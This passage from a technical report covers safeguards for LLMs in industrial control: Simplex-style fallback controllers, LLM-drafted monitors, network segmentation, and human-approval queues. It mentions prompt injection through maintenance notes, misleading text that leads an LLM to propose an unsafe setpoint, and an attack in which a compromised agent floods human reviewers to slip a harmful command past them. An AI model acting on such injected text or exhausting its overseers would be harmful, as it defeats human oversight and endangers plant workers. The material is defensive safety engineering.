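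The original Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for a complicated plant this may be impossible. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step. It works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller adds a series of commands that would bring the system to safety afterwards.
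3. The decision module simulates the whole series. If the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely, the module stores the series and carries out its first command.
4. If the series fails the test, or the test takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command in the series that it stored last time.

The system always has a tested plan for reaching a safe state, so it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. The proof requires an accurate model of the plant, a correct decision module and a safe initial plan. The simulation resembles plant validation, but it tests whether the plant could still reach a safe state after the next command, not whether the command is a good one.

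Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that had to swap places across a circle without colliding. With seven robots and some uncertainty about their positions or movements, the check took 1.5 to 2 ms on a 2.7 GHz laptop. The robots received a new command every 300 ms, so the check used less than 1% of the interval, not counting the time to compute the plans. In a harder test with 12 robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

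In a second test, groups of simulated F-16s flew towards each other. With four aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, where the required minimum was 1,500, and their paths were much straighter. It could use a smaller margin because it checked the actual situation instead of applying a cautious general rule. With three aircraft, the existing system broke the 1,500-foot minimum by letting two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart.

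Simulating the aircraft took more computation than simulating the robots. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. A single processor simulating 15 in turn would run less than four times faster than real time, and in the two seconds between decisions it could simulate only about the next seven seconds. A large chemical plant could present the same difficulty, since simulation took 94 seconds per decision in OperAItor.

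When no new series passes the check in time, the system stays safe but starts to follow its escape plan instead of operating normally. If an LLM replaced the advanced controller and needed 20 seconds for each command, while the plant needed one every second, the plant would spend nearly all its time following that plan. A two-speed design avoids this if the LLM and its fast controller together act as the advanced controller, because the decision module then checks only the fast controller's commands.

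### Using an LLM to write the monitor

An LLM can help write formal specifications, a slow and specialized job, before the plant starts. Ferrando supports this use but holds that the monitor itself must stay formal, because an LLM's answers come without guarantees and may arrive too late for a real-time system. Ferrando also suggests that an LLM could predict what a system will do next, so that the monitor could warn earlier. If the predictions proved unreliable, the monitor would go back to checking only what had happened.

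Raptis, Khan and two co-authors tried the first use on software for a water distribution system in three papers from 2025. The specifications were in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which lets a programmer attach conditions to Java code, such as what must be true before and after it runs. *LLM-based Generation of Formal Specification for Run-time Security Monitoring of ICS* compared an LLM's specifications with experts' specifications and found that the LLM could correctly infer key security properties with little guidance. *Synthesizing inline security monitors for ICS using Generative AI and FormalBench* reached a similar conclusion with GPT-4o, using the FormalBench evaluation framework both to generate the prompts and to assess the results.

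The third paper, *Cross-model evaluation of LLMs for generating formal specification* (2025), compared three models. GPT-4o closely followed the syntax and structure of the existing specifications, while DeepSeek-V3 described the system's behaviour in more detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash's specifications captured the concepts well but included constructs that a verification tool could not check. Raptis and colleagues conclude that LLMs can be useful assistants in this work but need training on the syntax and an interactive process for verifying their output. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

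A valid rule with the wrong meaning is more dangerous than a construct that no tool can check, because the tool rejects the construct but accepts the rule. An LLM might turn "within 200 ms" into "within 200 scans", which is two seconds on a PLC with a 10 ms cycle, and the monitor would still compile and run. Engineers soon notice a rule that is too strict because it causes false stops, but one that is too loose can go unnoticed until an accident. They can look for loose rules by altering a recording of normal operation so that the valve closes after 250 ms, then confirming that the monitor raises an alarm.

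*Automatic Recovery of Run-time Threats in Distributed Industrial Control Systems* extends the monitoring framework for the same water system so that engineers can specify recovery actions along with the conditions that trigger them. If an LLM drafts both, reviewers have to check the action at least as carefully as the condition, since an unnecessary recovery action could disturb a process that is running normally.

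### A robot safety agent with the LLM outside the loop

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, went from a written standard to a working monitor. During the design stage, an LLM reads ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. It extracts the quantities that matter and produces a condition that software can check. For a robot working near people, the condition is:

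distance to person ≥ top speed × signal delay + braking allowance

The same safety-margin formula applies here, with distance in place of temperature. The top speed is the fastest at which the person and the robot can approach each other, and the allowance is 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. At runtime, a camera and a small neural network locate people, and ordinary software checks the condition. The robot slows down when someone comes near and stops when they come too close, all without the LLM.

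The monitor runs on two identical small computers with an inexpensive processor, the Rockchip RK3588. Across three scenes and 10,000 cycles, the average delay from camera to decision was 35 to 40 ms, and the longest was 57.66 ms. If the gap between a person and a robot closes at 2 metres per second, for example, it shrinks by about 7 cm during the average delay in the simplest scene and by 11.5 cm during the longest delay. With an AI judge that takes 1.2 seconds in place of the monitor, the gap would shrink by 2.4 metres.

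Huang and colleagues call 57.66 ms the worst-case execution time, but it is the longest time they observed, not a proven upper bound. Their 10,000 cycles, at 35 ms each, cover about six minutes of operation, and a machine that runs for years may well produce a slower one. The software orders an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds its time limit, so a slow cycle should halt the robot instead of leaving a person unprotected. The measured delay also includes only the time up to the decision to stop. If the stop signal passes through a PLC with a 12 ms cycle, it can take nearly 24 ms more, or another 5 cm.

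The two computers monitor each other for faults. They detected a hung neural processor in 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. Detecting a sensor fault took about two seconds because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. The second computer keeps working while the first restarts, but the robot has no backup during that time. Restarting took about 40 seconds after the more serious faults.

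The translation from the standard is the least tested part. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the LLM extracts the right condition, and they leave engineers to verify the result. Some values, such as the braking distance of a particular robot, can't come from a standard and have to come from the manufacturer or a measurement. An LLM asked for one may invent a plausible number.

The researchers also tested, this time on a workstation, whether more advanced software could recognize unfamiliar objects and dangerous behaviour. The average area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour. On one collection of objects it was only 0.45. Even if an LLM had translated the rules accurately, rules that depend on such judgements would cause many false stops or miss many real dangers.

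### When the plant has no safe stopped state

A robot arm can usually stop, so its fallback can be very simple. Other processes remain dangerous when everything is switched off. In a reactor whose contents release heat, cutting the power stops the cooling pump while the reaction continues. The fallback has to shut off the feed and keep the coolant flowing, perhaps for hours.

When a plant doesn't fail safely by itself, Sha and colleagues add a dedicated safety controller. All communication with the equipment can go through that controller, so it can lock out the advanced one. Mehmood and colleagues require an escape plan that the plant could follow forever. For their aircraft, one such plan was to fly in circles that never cross, which gives people time to step in. Real aircraft run out of fuel, and a reactor has similar limits. If the emergency water tank lasts 20 minutes but the reaction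 needs 30 minutes to die down, the plan only delays the danger, and an operator must find more water before the tank is empty.

The limit in the safety-margin formula also has to change. Suppose the reactor's contents spoil at 90 °C, but above 85 °C the reaction produces heat faster than the emergency cooling can remove it. Once the temperature passes 85 °C, the fallback can no longer keep it from reaching 90 °C, so the margin must be measured from 85 °C. With a 4-second delay and 3 °C of overshoot, the decision module has to switch at 80 °C.

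A fallback controller is also useless if the fault disables the equipment it needs. For example, a faster monitor might not have saved the OperAItor plant when its distillation column lost most of its cooling. Such a plant may need physical backup, such as a second cooling pump with its own power supply, before it is worth making the monitor milliseconds faster.

Lanotte and colleagues note that the earliest designs for enforcing rules at runtime simply terminated a program that broke one. That may be the right response on a press, but a reactor is worse off with no controller than with a slightly faulty one, so monitors in industrial systems need a different default. If the monitor crashes or misses its own deadline, control should pass to the fallback controller, which must be able to run without the monitor.

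The handover can disturb the process. Sha and colleagues first run a replacement controller on live data with its output disconnected, and let it take over only after its output has settled. A fallback can run this way all the time, so that it adds no start-up delay to *D* and already has the plant's current state when it takes over.

Returning control to the advanced controller takes more care than switching to the fallback. Black-Box Simplex switches back as soon as a new plan passes the check, which worked for robots that recover in seconds. But a chemical process may take an hour to settle after each change, and every needless switch reduces production. A sensible rule would be to keep the fallback running until the plant has stayed well inside its limits for a set time, and to require an operator's agreement before switching back if the same fault has triggered the fallback before.

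## Network segmentation, filtering and encryption

A fallback controller can protect a plant from a faulty LLM, but not from an intruder who can reach the fallback too. Segmentation limits how far an intruder can get from one compromised computer. Fast attacks by AI agents make good boundaries more valuable. According to Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen reported in October 2026 that AI agents in its laboratory had got from the edge of an industrial network to its control network in just over 16 minutes.

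Network security adds delay in three separate ways. Dividing the network delays only messages that cross a boundary. Inspecting traffic at the boundary adds the time it takes to examine each message. Authenticating or encrypting messages adds computation at both ends, even for messages that stay within one zone.

### Zones, conduits and the buffer network

IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It defines a zone as a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit as a controlled connection between zones. Zones need not match the levels of the Purdue model. Two packaging lines at the same level could each be a separate zone, to keep trouble on one from spreading to the other.

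Designers give each zone and conduit a target security level, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series that lists these requirements, specifies what a system must be able to do and lets engineers choose how to do it. It permits exceptions where a requirement would conflict with the plant's basic operation, though engineers may then need to add other protection.

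A buffer network, called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), usually sits between the office and the plant. No connection runs directly between the two, so a message leaving the plant crosses two boundaries and stops at a server in between. An office computer that needs last week's temperatures, for example, gets them from a copy in the DMZ, not from the plant's own database.

### A reading out and a setpoint back

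The table shows the path of a temperature reading from a tank to a hosted LLM, and of a proposed setpoint back to the tank's PLC. All times are illustrative. The model's 21 seconds come from the earlier example, in which the hosted model reasons for 2,000 tokens before it answers.

| Step | Longest delay |
| --- | --- |
| A server in the plant polls the PLC for the temperature | 1 s |
| The reading waits for the next batch to the buffer network | 5 s |
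| A firewall inspects the batch | 0.002 s |
| The buffer server encrypts the batch and sends it on | 0.05 s |
| The model answers, including network time | 21 s |
| The proposal waits in the buffer network until a program in the plant collects it | 5 s |
| A firewall inspects the proposal | 0.002 s |
| A command gate checks it | 0.001 s |
| The PLC applies it | 0.024 s |
| Total | about 32 s |

Inspection, encryption and the gate together take 0.055 seconds, less than 0.2% of the total. The two waits for a scheduled transfer together take 10 seconds. Moving data every half second instead of every five seconds would save 9 seconds, while eliminating the firewall's delay would save 4 milliseconds. An owner who finds the loop too slow should therefore check the transfer schedule before the firewall.

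The PLC keeps controlling the tank with the old setpoint during those 32 seconds, because its own loop stays inside the zone.

### Pushing data out

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), published with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, describes traffic from OT as mainly one-way, with few inbound connections. This fits CISA's 2025 guidance, which advises against giving AI systems standing access to the plant.

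If an LLM provider has a standing login to the plant, anyone who breaks into the provider can use it. If the plant instead starts every transfer and accepts no connections from outside, the intruder can still read the exported data and falsify the model's answers, but has no ready-made path to the controllers.

Plants can enforce this with a firewall or a data diode. A firewall can refuse connections that start outside while still letting a reply return on a connection that started inside, which is how the program in the table collects the proposed setpoint. A data diode is stricter because its hardware carries signals in one direction only, for instance through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Neither an acknowledgement nor a setpoint from the LLM can come back through it.

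Most network protocols rely on acknowledgements, so a diode needs software on each side to act as the other end of the connection. The sender also can't tell whether a batch arrived. It may number the batches and send each one twice, so that if the first copy is lost, the second arrives one interval later.

One-way transfer suits an LLM that gives advice. The model can analyze the exported data without a time limit, and staff can read its conclusions outside the control zone. The language model at the beverage plant only answered questions, so it could have worked from exported data too. But a remote LLM can't close a control loop through a diode, because the diode blocks setpoints sent into the control zone.

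A second diode pointing inwards would restore the loop, but it could also let in a harmful setpoint. The plant could reduce that danger by limiting the inward message to something very small, such as a tank number and a temperature. Ordinary software can check two numbers completely, but not a page of text, which might contain instructions aimed at another language model inside the plant. The explanation for the setpoint can stay outside, where people can read it.

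### Where to draw the boundary

Messages within a zone don't wait for a boundary firewall, so well-placed zone boundaries can avoid slowing the fast loop. On the packaging line, the sensor, classifier, PLC and reject arm all belong in one zone, so that firewall delay doesn't reduce the line's 18 ms of slack.

If the owner moves the classifier to a shared server in another zone, the image has to cross the firewall on the way out and the verdict on the way back. At 2 ms per crossing (again illustrative), the slack falls to 14 ms, which is still enough. A motion controller with a 50-microsecond cycle couldn't tolerate even one crossing, which would take as long as 40 cycles.

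CISA's zero-trust guidance also recommends separating control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder in a control system can't disable a safety system. For a light curtain that must stop a machine within 1 ms, the boundary has to enclose the whole safety function, including the sensor, the safety controller and the circuit that stops the drives. Status reports can cross the boundary because nothing urgent depends on them.

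Boundaries can be much finer than this. The guidance mentions permissions to read or write individual data points in a PLC. For example, an LLM might be allowed to read every temperature in the tank area but write only one setpoint. If the PLC enforces these permissions itself, they add no network crossing. Many older PLCs can't, so a device in front of them has to enforce the permissions instead.

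According to the guidance, each zone should also be able to run without the others. A plant can test this during a planned stop by disconnecting the conduit. If the line then halts, somebody has mistakenly put the LLM, or something else outside the zone, on the critical path.

### Sharing a cable

Zones can sometimes share cables. A virtual network (VLAN) labels each message so that the switches can keep groups of equipment apart. This adds almost no delay, but according to the guidance, staff can misconfigure VLANs and write rules that permit too much.

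Sharing a cable can also delay control messages when other traffic is heavy. On a 100 Mbit/s link, a full-size 1,500-byte message takes 120 microseconds to send. A motion command with a 50-microsecond cycle waits more than two cycles if it arrives just after such a message starts. Exporting large amounts of data to an LLM could cause many of these delays. An example in CISA's 2025 guidance limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth, but an average limit doesn't prevent a single badly timed message from delaying a command.

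Time-sensitive networking (TSN), a set of extensions to ordinary Ethernet, deals with this by reserving time slots. Ulbricht, Senk and colleagues (2022), in *TSN-FlexTest*, measured its effect on a testbed of off-the-shelf hardware. Scheduled, high-priority traffic got the same service as it would on dedicated wires, even when competing traffic overloaded the link by 200%, but the senders had to keep to the same clock as the switches. Priority alone did not produce strict guarantees. A plant can therefore run control traffic and LLM exports over the same cable if it schedules the control traffic properly.

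### Inspecting traffic at the boundary

The simplest firewalls check the addresses on a message and whether it belongs to a permitted connection. This is enough to stop an office printer from contacting a PLC, but not to let an LLM's server read a temperature without also letting it change one, because both requests may go to the same address. The firewall then needs deep packet inspection, reading the industrial command inside the message. This takes longer, and the firewall must be able to parse the protocol, which may be proprietary.

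The delay a firewall adds depends heavily on the device, its rules and the traffic. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2023) states that common firewalls would harm real-time traffic to an unacceptable degree, but gives no measurement. The claim is plausible for the safety functions the paper covers, which must respond in around 10 ms, particularly for the slowest messages. It can't be true of every deadline, though. If a setpoint changes once a minute, a firewall would have to hold the message for 600 ms to use up even 1% of the interval.

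As with a command gate, an owner who wants to put a firewall on a faster path should time it under the plant's heaviest traffic, with all its rules loaded. The equipment need not be expensive. The testbed that Ulbricht and colleagues built from ordinary parts measured time to a precision of 15 nanoseconds.

### Filtering inside the switch

Some filtering can happen in the switches that already carry the traffic. Ihle, Lindner and Menth (2024), in *P4-PSFP*, programmed the TSN filtering standard into a hardware switch that handles 100 Gbit/s per port. Every message on a protected stream goes through three steps:

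1. A filter identifies the stream from the addresses or the VLAN label, and can reject messages that are too large.
2. A gate checks whether the message has arrived in its time slot.
3. A meter checks whether the sender is using more bandwidth than it reserved.

The switch works at the full speed of the link and supports up to 35,840 streams, depending on how it identifies them. Ihle and colleagues stress that the gate can only forward or drop a message, and can't hold it until the right moment. The main risk to production is therefore that messages are dropped rather than delayed.

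An occasional missing message may be harmless. In 5G-ACIA's example, the application keeps running after two missing messages in a row but fails at the third. But the standard also has an optional setting that closes the gate after a single message in the wrong slot and keeps it closed until somebody reopens it. This would quickly block an attacker who floods the network, but it would also cut off a legitimate controller whose clock had drifted. For a stream that the plant can't run without, it is safer to drop individual messages and raise an alarm.

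Adding a stream to the schedule can mean reworking it. If three streams repeat every 2, 3 and 4 time steps, the combined pattern repeats every 12. A fourth stream that repeats every 5 steps lengthens the pattern to 60, and engineers have to work out the slots again. An LLM's traffic rarely needs such precise timing, so it is better left unscheduled and sent in the time that the control streams don't use.

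A filter of this kind does not check messages against the state or limits of the process. A message that sets the tank to 95 °C passes all three steps if it is the right size and arrives on time. The command gate or the PLC still has to enforce the setpoint limit.

### Inspecting a copy

Passive inspection does not delay traffic. A device called a tap copies every message to a separate computer while the original continues to its destination. CISA's zero-trust guidance favours passive methods for older equipment because active scanning can cause a false stop by knocking an old device offline.

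*TSNZeek* (Ergenç, Schenderlein and Fischer, 2023) describes an open-source monitor for TSN traffic. It extends an existing monitor, Zeek, to parse two TSN protocols and detect attacks on them, such as forged sequence numbers that make a switch discard genuine messages. On a network of three switches, the monitor ran on an ordinary desktop processor connected to one of them and detected every attack in the test.

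Their headline figure, about 5% extra processor load, is the increase from adding TSN support to Zeek. The monitoring software's whole load rose from 25% to 45% as traffic rose from 50 to 250 Mbit/s, and the program that detected attacks added about another 25%. None of this slowed the controllers, because the monitor ran on its own computer.

The monitor took up to 2 ms to receive and decode a message, before the detection program had examined it. A message with a deadline of less than a millisecond will already have arrived by then. Ergenç and colleagues point out that the delay hardly matters for a monitor but would matter for a system that tried to block the attack. An alert after 2 ms is effectively immediate when an intruder spends minutes exploring the network.

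In the test, the monitor also falsely reported an attack when the researchers inserted an ordinary Ethernet hub and some messages arrived late and out of order. If a plant let such a monitor close connections automatically, cheap replacement hardware could stop production.

### Authentication and encryption

Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, while encryption hides its contents. Most OT networks use neither, according to CISA, so a PLC will typically execute any correctly formed command that reaches it.

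The agency considers authentication more important than encryption in most of OT. An intruder who can forge a command can ruin the contents of a tank, but gains little from reading its temperature. Both methods may depend on certificates, and an expired certificate tends to cause less disruption when it is used only for authentication. An encrypted link that refuses the certificate stops carrying messages, whereas the receiver of signed but readable messages can still act on them and raise an alarm. Acting on the message is a sensible default for a signal that opens a circuit breaker. For a setpoint from an LLM, it would be better to reject the message and keep the old setpoint.

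The speed of authentication depends on the method. A message authentication code uses a secret key that the sender and receiver share, and is quick to compute. A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature. This makes keys easier to manage but usually takes far more computation.

Power substations have some of the tightest time limits. IEC 61850, the substation communication standard, allows 3 ms for the most urgent messages, such as an order to open a breaker, including processing at both ends. Suppose a message takes 1 ms without any security, which leaves 2 ms of slack. An authentication code that takes 0.05 ms at each end uses 5% of the slack. A signature that takes 4 ms on the small processor in a protection relay exceeds the limit before the message is sent. The timings in this example are illustrative, and an engineer would need to time the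 slowest relay in the substation.

Encryption in dedicated hardware can be much faster than any of the methods above. *Physical Layer Encryption for Industrial Ethernet in Gigabit Optical Links* (Pérez-Resa, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues, 2024) describes work from 2018 in which an FPGA encrypted everything on a 1 Gbit/s optical link, including the gaps between messages. Encryption took 192 nanoseconds, and decryption took about as long. The system used no extra bandwidth, and an eavesdropper couldn't tell when the plant was busy.

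For contrast, they cite a 2005 test in which commercial equipment for IPsec, a common way to encrypt traffic between networks, added 50 to 350 ms. The table compares these measurements with three time limits. It also includes a forwarding engine by Choi and colleagues, which Ihle and colleagues cite, to show roughly how long a fast network device takes just to pass a message on.

| Measured step | Delay | Share of a 50-microsecond drive cycle | Share of the 3 ms substation limit | Share of a 10 ms PLC scan |
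| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical link encryption and decryption (2018) | about 0.38 microseconds | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Forwarding by one 100 Gbit/s device | under 6.25 microseconds | under 12.5% | under 0.2% | under 0.06% |
| IPsec equipment (2005) | 50 to 350 ms | 1,000 to 7,000 cycles | 17 to 117 times the limit | 5 to 35 scans |

The IPsec figures are too old to describe a device on sale today, and Pérez-Resa and colleagues themselves put the usual delay in the range of milliseconds. They still show that encryption can add anywhere from nanoseconds to a third of a second, depending on where it happens and what performs it.

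The optical method protects one link at a time, so a message that crosses five links must be encrypted and decrypted five times. This takes about 1.9 microseconds in total, or 4% of the shortest cycle. The method also doesn't authenticate messages. With this type of cipher, an intruder who can alter the signal can change a message without being able to read it.

Encryption can cause particular trouble for safety messages. Doebbert and colleagues explain that safety protocols are designed for unreliable networks. These protocols number messages, attach checksums, and treat a late message as an error, so a slow encryption device could trigger a stop even if it delivered every message intact. The checksum calculations are also based on the assumption that each bit is equally likely to be wrong. Some encryption algorithms change the pattern of errors, and engineers are still debating how to combine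 encryption with the checksums.

CISA's guidance avoids most of these problems by keeping encryption out of the fastest control loops. It recommends encrypting traffic that enters or leaves the control network, and allows a gateway to handle encryption for old controllers that can't. Real-time process values that change constantly are often not worth encrypting where computing power is scarce. A gateway just outside the firewall can also decrypt incoming messages so that the firewall can inspect them.

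None of these methods tests whether a command is sensible. If misleading text causes an LLM to request 95 °C, its server will sign and encrypt that request like any other.

### When security itself stops the plant

Under the general rule in IEC's standard, security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures. The standard adds that office security measures, as companies often deploy them, can cause such a loss. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is good practice for email but dangerous when an operator is trying to shut down a reactor.

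The rule allows a security measure to interrupt nonessential functions temporarily, so each plant has to decide which functions are essential. In IEC's example, engineering support might be nonessential. An LLM that suggests more efficient setpoints probably is too, so its connection can fail closed. If the firewall breaks or a certificate expires, the proposals stop and the PLC keeps running. An emergency stop should never depend on that firewall. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, modifies the clause on essential functions, so the wording for individual components may soon change.

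The same tension arises with zero trust, an approach to security that trusts no computer or person just for being inside the network. It checks each request for access and assumes that an intruder is already inside. In an office, a central server can be used to approve every connection. If a plant did the same, its control loop and its operators would depend on that server.

CISA and its partners call wholesale use of office methods in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible". They recommend stricter checks where people and data enter the plant, and lighter ones near the equipment. Remote users connect through a single hardened computer that requires a second proof of identity. Operators keep emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, and closely audit their use afterwards. The plant keeps its accounts separate from the office's, so that a stolen office password doesn't also give access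 to the plant. An LLM would likewise have a separate identity with narrow permissions, checked at the conduit and not on every PLC scan.

Firewalls and other boundary devices need security updates more often than controllers do, because they enforce the segmentation. If an update takes a firewall out of service for five minutes and there is no spare, a fast loop that crosses it also stops for five minutes, while loops inside the zone keep running.

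Owners also have to plan for cutting a zone off during an attack. According to the guidance, sudden isolation can disrupt a process or cause an accident, so security staff should work out with operators which functions can continue and for how long. A plant with an LLM supervisor should include the model in that plan, because the last setpoint it sent before isolation may be fine for an hour but wrong after the next change of product.

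### A hosted model or a smaller one inside the plant

A model inside the plant avoids the waits in the buffer network. The table adds those waits to the earlier illustrative response times, in which the hosted model generates 100 tokens per second and the local one 40. The local model has its own zone next to the control zone and exchanges data with it immediately instead of in batches.

| Answer | Hosted model, whole loop | Local model, whole loop |
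| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare command, 50 tokens | about 12 s | about 2 s |
| 2,000 tokens of reasoning, then the command | about 32 s | about 52 s |

The local model gives short answers sooner because the hosted model spends most of its time waiting for transfers. The hosted model is faster when the task needs long reasoning, since generation speed then matters more. More frequent transfers would speed up only the hosted model, and better hardware in the plant would speed up only the local one.

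Capability is harder to compare because it depends so much on the task. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that kept up with much larger ones, but only on the simple task of choosing heating commands. In OperAItor's simulated chemical plant, the local Mistral model took more than three times as long per decision as GPT-5 nano. A small model that needs more retries can lose all the time it saved on the network.

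The strongest argument for a local model is that it avoids exposing plant data to outside parties. CISA's 2025 guidance advises against sharing sensitive data with models that outside parties host or control. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents are the most valuable to an attacker, and they stay valuable for years. Temperatures and flow rates go out of date quickly, but they can reveal what a plant is making. If a provider trains a model on them, traces may remain in the model. A foreign provider may also have to obey its own government's orders. The guidance suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on the premises without a continuous internet connection.

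An owner can reduce the exposure by sending less data. A hosted model may not need the recipe to detect that one tank heats more slowly than its neighbours. But if the withheld information explains the fault, the model will give worse advice, and the owner has no general way to know this in advance.

A local model can still read malicious instructions hidden in a maintenance note, and it is much closer to the controllers than a remote model. Putting it directly in the control zone would lose much of the benefit of segmentation, so it should have its own zone, with a conduit that carries only the readings it needs and the few setpoints it may propose. For security software, the zero-trust guidance recommends that a server in the buffer network download updates and push them inwards, and the same arrangement would work for updating the model.

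A plant can also use both a hosted and a local model. The hosted model can spend minutes searching exported data for wasted energy or early signs of wear, while the local one proposes routine setpoints. If the hosted model recommends a change, an operator can read the recommendation outside the control zone and then enter the new setpoint inside it.

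## Human approval

An operator who reads an LLM's recommendation and then types in the new setpoint is also a safeguard, and nearly always the slowest one. A rule check can take less than a millisecond and a simulation a minute or two, but an operator who is busy, for example on a phone call, may take longer to respond. But an operator can notice things the rules don't cover, such as a smell of solvent or a contractor working beside the tank.

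### Before, during or after the action

People can oversee an LLM's commands at three points, and the timing determines what they can prevent.

| Form of oversight | Can it prevent harm? | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each action | Yes, if the person recognizes the bad command | The wait and the review must both fit within the deadline |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Only if the person notices and acts soon enough | Noticing, deciding and the equipment's response must take less time than the harm |
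| Review afterwards | No, but it can prevent a repetition | No fixed limit, though it should come before the next similar action |

The tank that heats by 0.5 °C per second spoils its contents 40 seconds after a bad setpoint. If a supervisor notices after 15 seconds and decides in 10, the heater has 15 seconds to respond. If another alarm keeps the supervisor busy for the first 30 seconds, the same 10-second decision leaves the heater no time to respond, and the contents spoil. If the system had required approval beforehand, it would have held the command for as long as the operator needed, and the tank would have stayed at 70 °C.

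Developers of software agents already mix these forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules for its Operator agent. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent platform can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that the person can change the details first. The second option would suit a plant, because an operator could lower a proposed setpoint from 84 to 80 °C without requesting a new proposal from the LLM.

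### A human in the loop for fast decisions

CISA's 2025 guidance advises owners to keep a human in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, citing "safety concerns and latency limitations". The safety reason is clear, but the latency reason is puzzling because adding a person makes the loop slower. Nobody could approve every scan of a PLC with a 10 ms scan cycle, which completes 12,000 scans during a two-minute review.

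The advice makes sense if the owner restricts the LLM to infrequent decisions, such as changing a setpoint a few times a day, or if the operator approves limits in advance and ordinary software enforces them. For example, the operator might allow any setpoint from 65 to 80 °C, changing by at most 2 °C per minute, until the end of the shift. An LLM that revises the setpoint once a minute makes 480 changes in eight hours. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 16 hours. Spending half an hour on the limits instead would average less than 4 seconds per change, and no change would have to wait for the operator.

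But the operator can't foresee every state of the plant, so the permission should also lapse when the tank changes mode or its level falls too low.

Whether this counts as having a human in the loop depends on the definition. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (2026), use the term for the explicit and continuous involvement of people in perception, decisions and control. An operator who sets the limits would meet that definition only if they also kept watching the tank.

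### One operator and a queue

Approval takes longer than the review itself when requests have to queue. In this illustrative example, one operator needs 2 minutes per request on average, and so can handle at most 30 an hour. Requests arrive at random, the operator takes them in order, and review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long). The mean time from request to decision, in minutes, is:

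60 ÷ (30 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean time to a decision | Slowest 1 in 20 take more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33% | 3 min | 9 min |
| 20 | 67% | 6 min | 18 min |
| 27 | 90% | 20 min | 60 min |
| 28 | 93% | 30 min | 90 min |

At 20 requests an hour, the average request waits 4 minutes and then takes 2 minutes to review. At 27 an hour, the average wait is 18 minutes, although the operator is still idle for 6 minutes an hour. The operator can't use quiet periods to review requests that haven't arrived yet, and has little spare time to catch up after a burst. At 28 an hour, the average wait rises to 28 minutes. At 30 an hour, the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing.

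If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the waits would halve, and the mean time from request to decision would be 4 minutes at 20 requests an hour and 11 minutes at 27. A standard request form might make review times more uniform.

The fastest fault in OperAItor's simulated chemical plant left about 290 seconds for a decision. At 20 requests an hour, about 45% of decisions would take longer than that, even if the LLM proposed its action instantly. If the operator interrupted other work to handle the urgent request, about 9% would still be late. For the reactor in the fallback example, even a 60-second delay would have been too long, so an operator can't decide when its fallback controller takes over.

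If a request waits 20 minutes for approval, the readings it is based on are 20 minutes old, so the system should check it again against current readings after approval. Requests should expire if they wait too long. Emergency cooling shouldn't have to wait for an operator or an AI judge.

### Approving only the exceptions

An owner can shorten the queue by letting a command gate approve routine requests and send only the exceptions to the operator. If the gate approves 80% of 27 requests an hour, 5.4 an hour go to the operator. At 2 minutes each, the mean time to a decision falls from 20 minutes to 2.4.

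The exceptions are likely to be the harder requests, though. If each takes 5 minutes, the operator can handle only 12 an hour, and the mean time is about 9 minutes, still less than half the original figure. But if half of the 27 requests are exceptions during a fault, the operator receives 13.5 an hour and falls further behind until the fault ends. A second operator sharing the queue would reduce the mean to about 7 minutes, so it may be worth having someone on call.

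The other risk is that no person sees the commands the gate approves. If 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful, the plant carries out a harmful command about every 46 hours. Reviewing a random sample afterwards could reveal a bad rule in the gate before it did more damage, and would keep the operator familiar with what normal commands look like. It would not stop the harmful commands already carried out.

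Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that a gate uses up each time it escalates a command. A rule such as "if in doubt, ask the operator" is therefore less safe than it looks, because every needless request leaves less time for necessary ones. Turan also modelled an attack that floods the reviewer with requests. An intruder who controlled an LLM agent could do this by submitting harmless but unusual commands and hiding a harmful one among them. Limiting how many exceptions one agent can submit per hour would help, and reaching the limit should raise an alarm. Turan's results come from modelling, and he or she presents them as a reason to run a study with people.

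### Evidence on response times, alarms and fatigue

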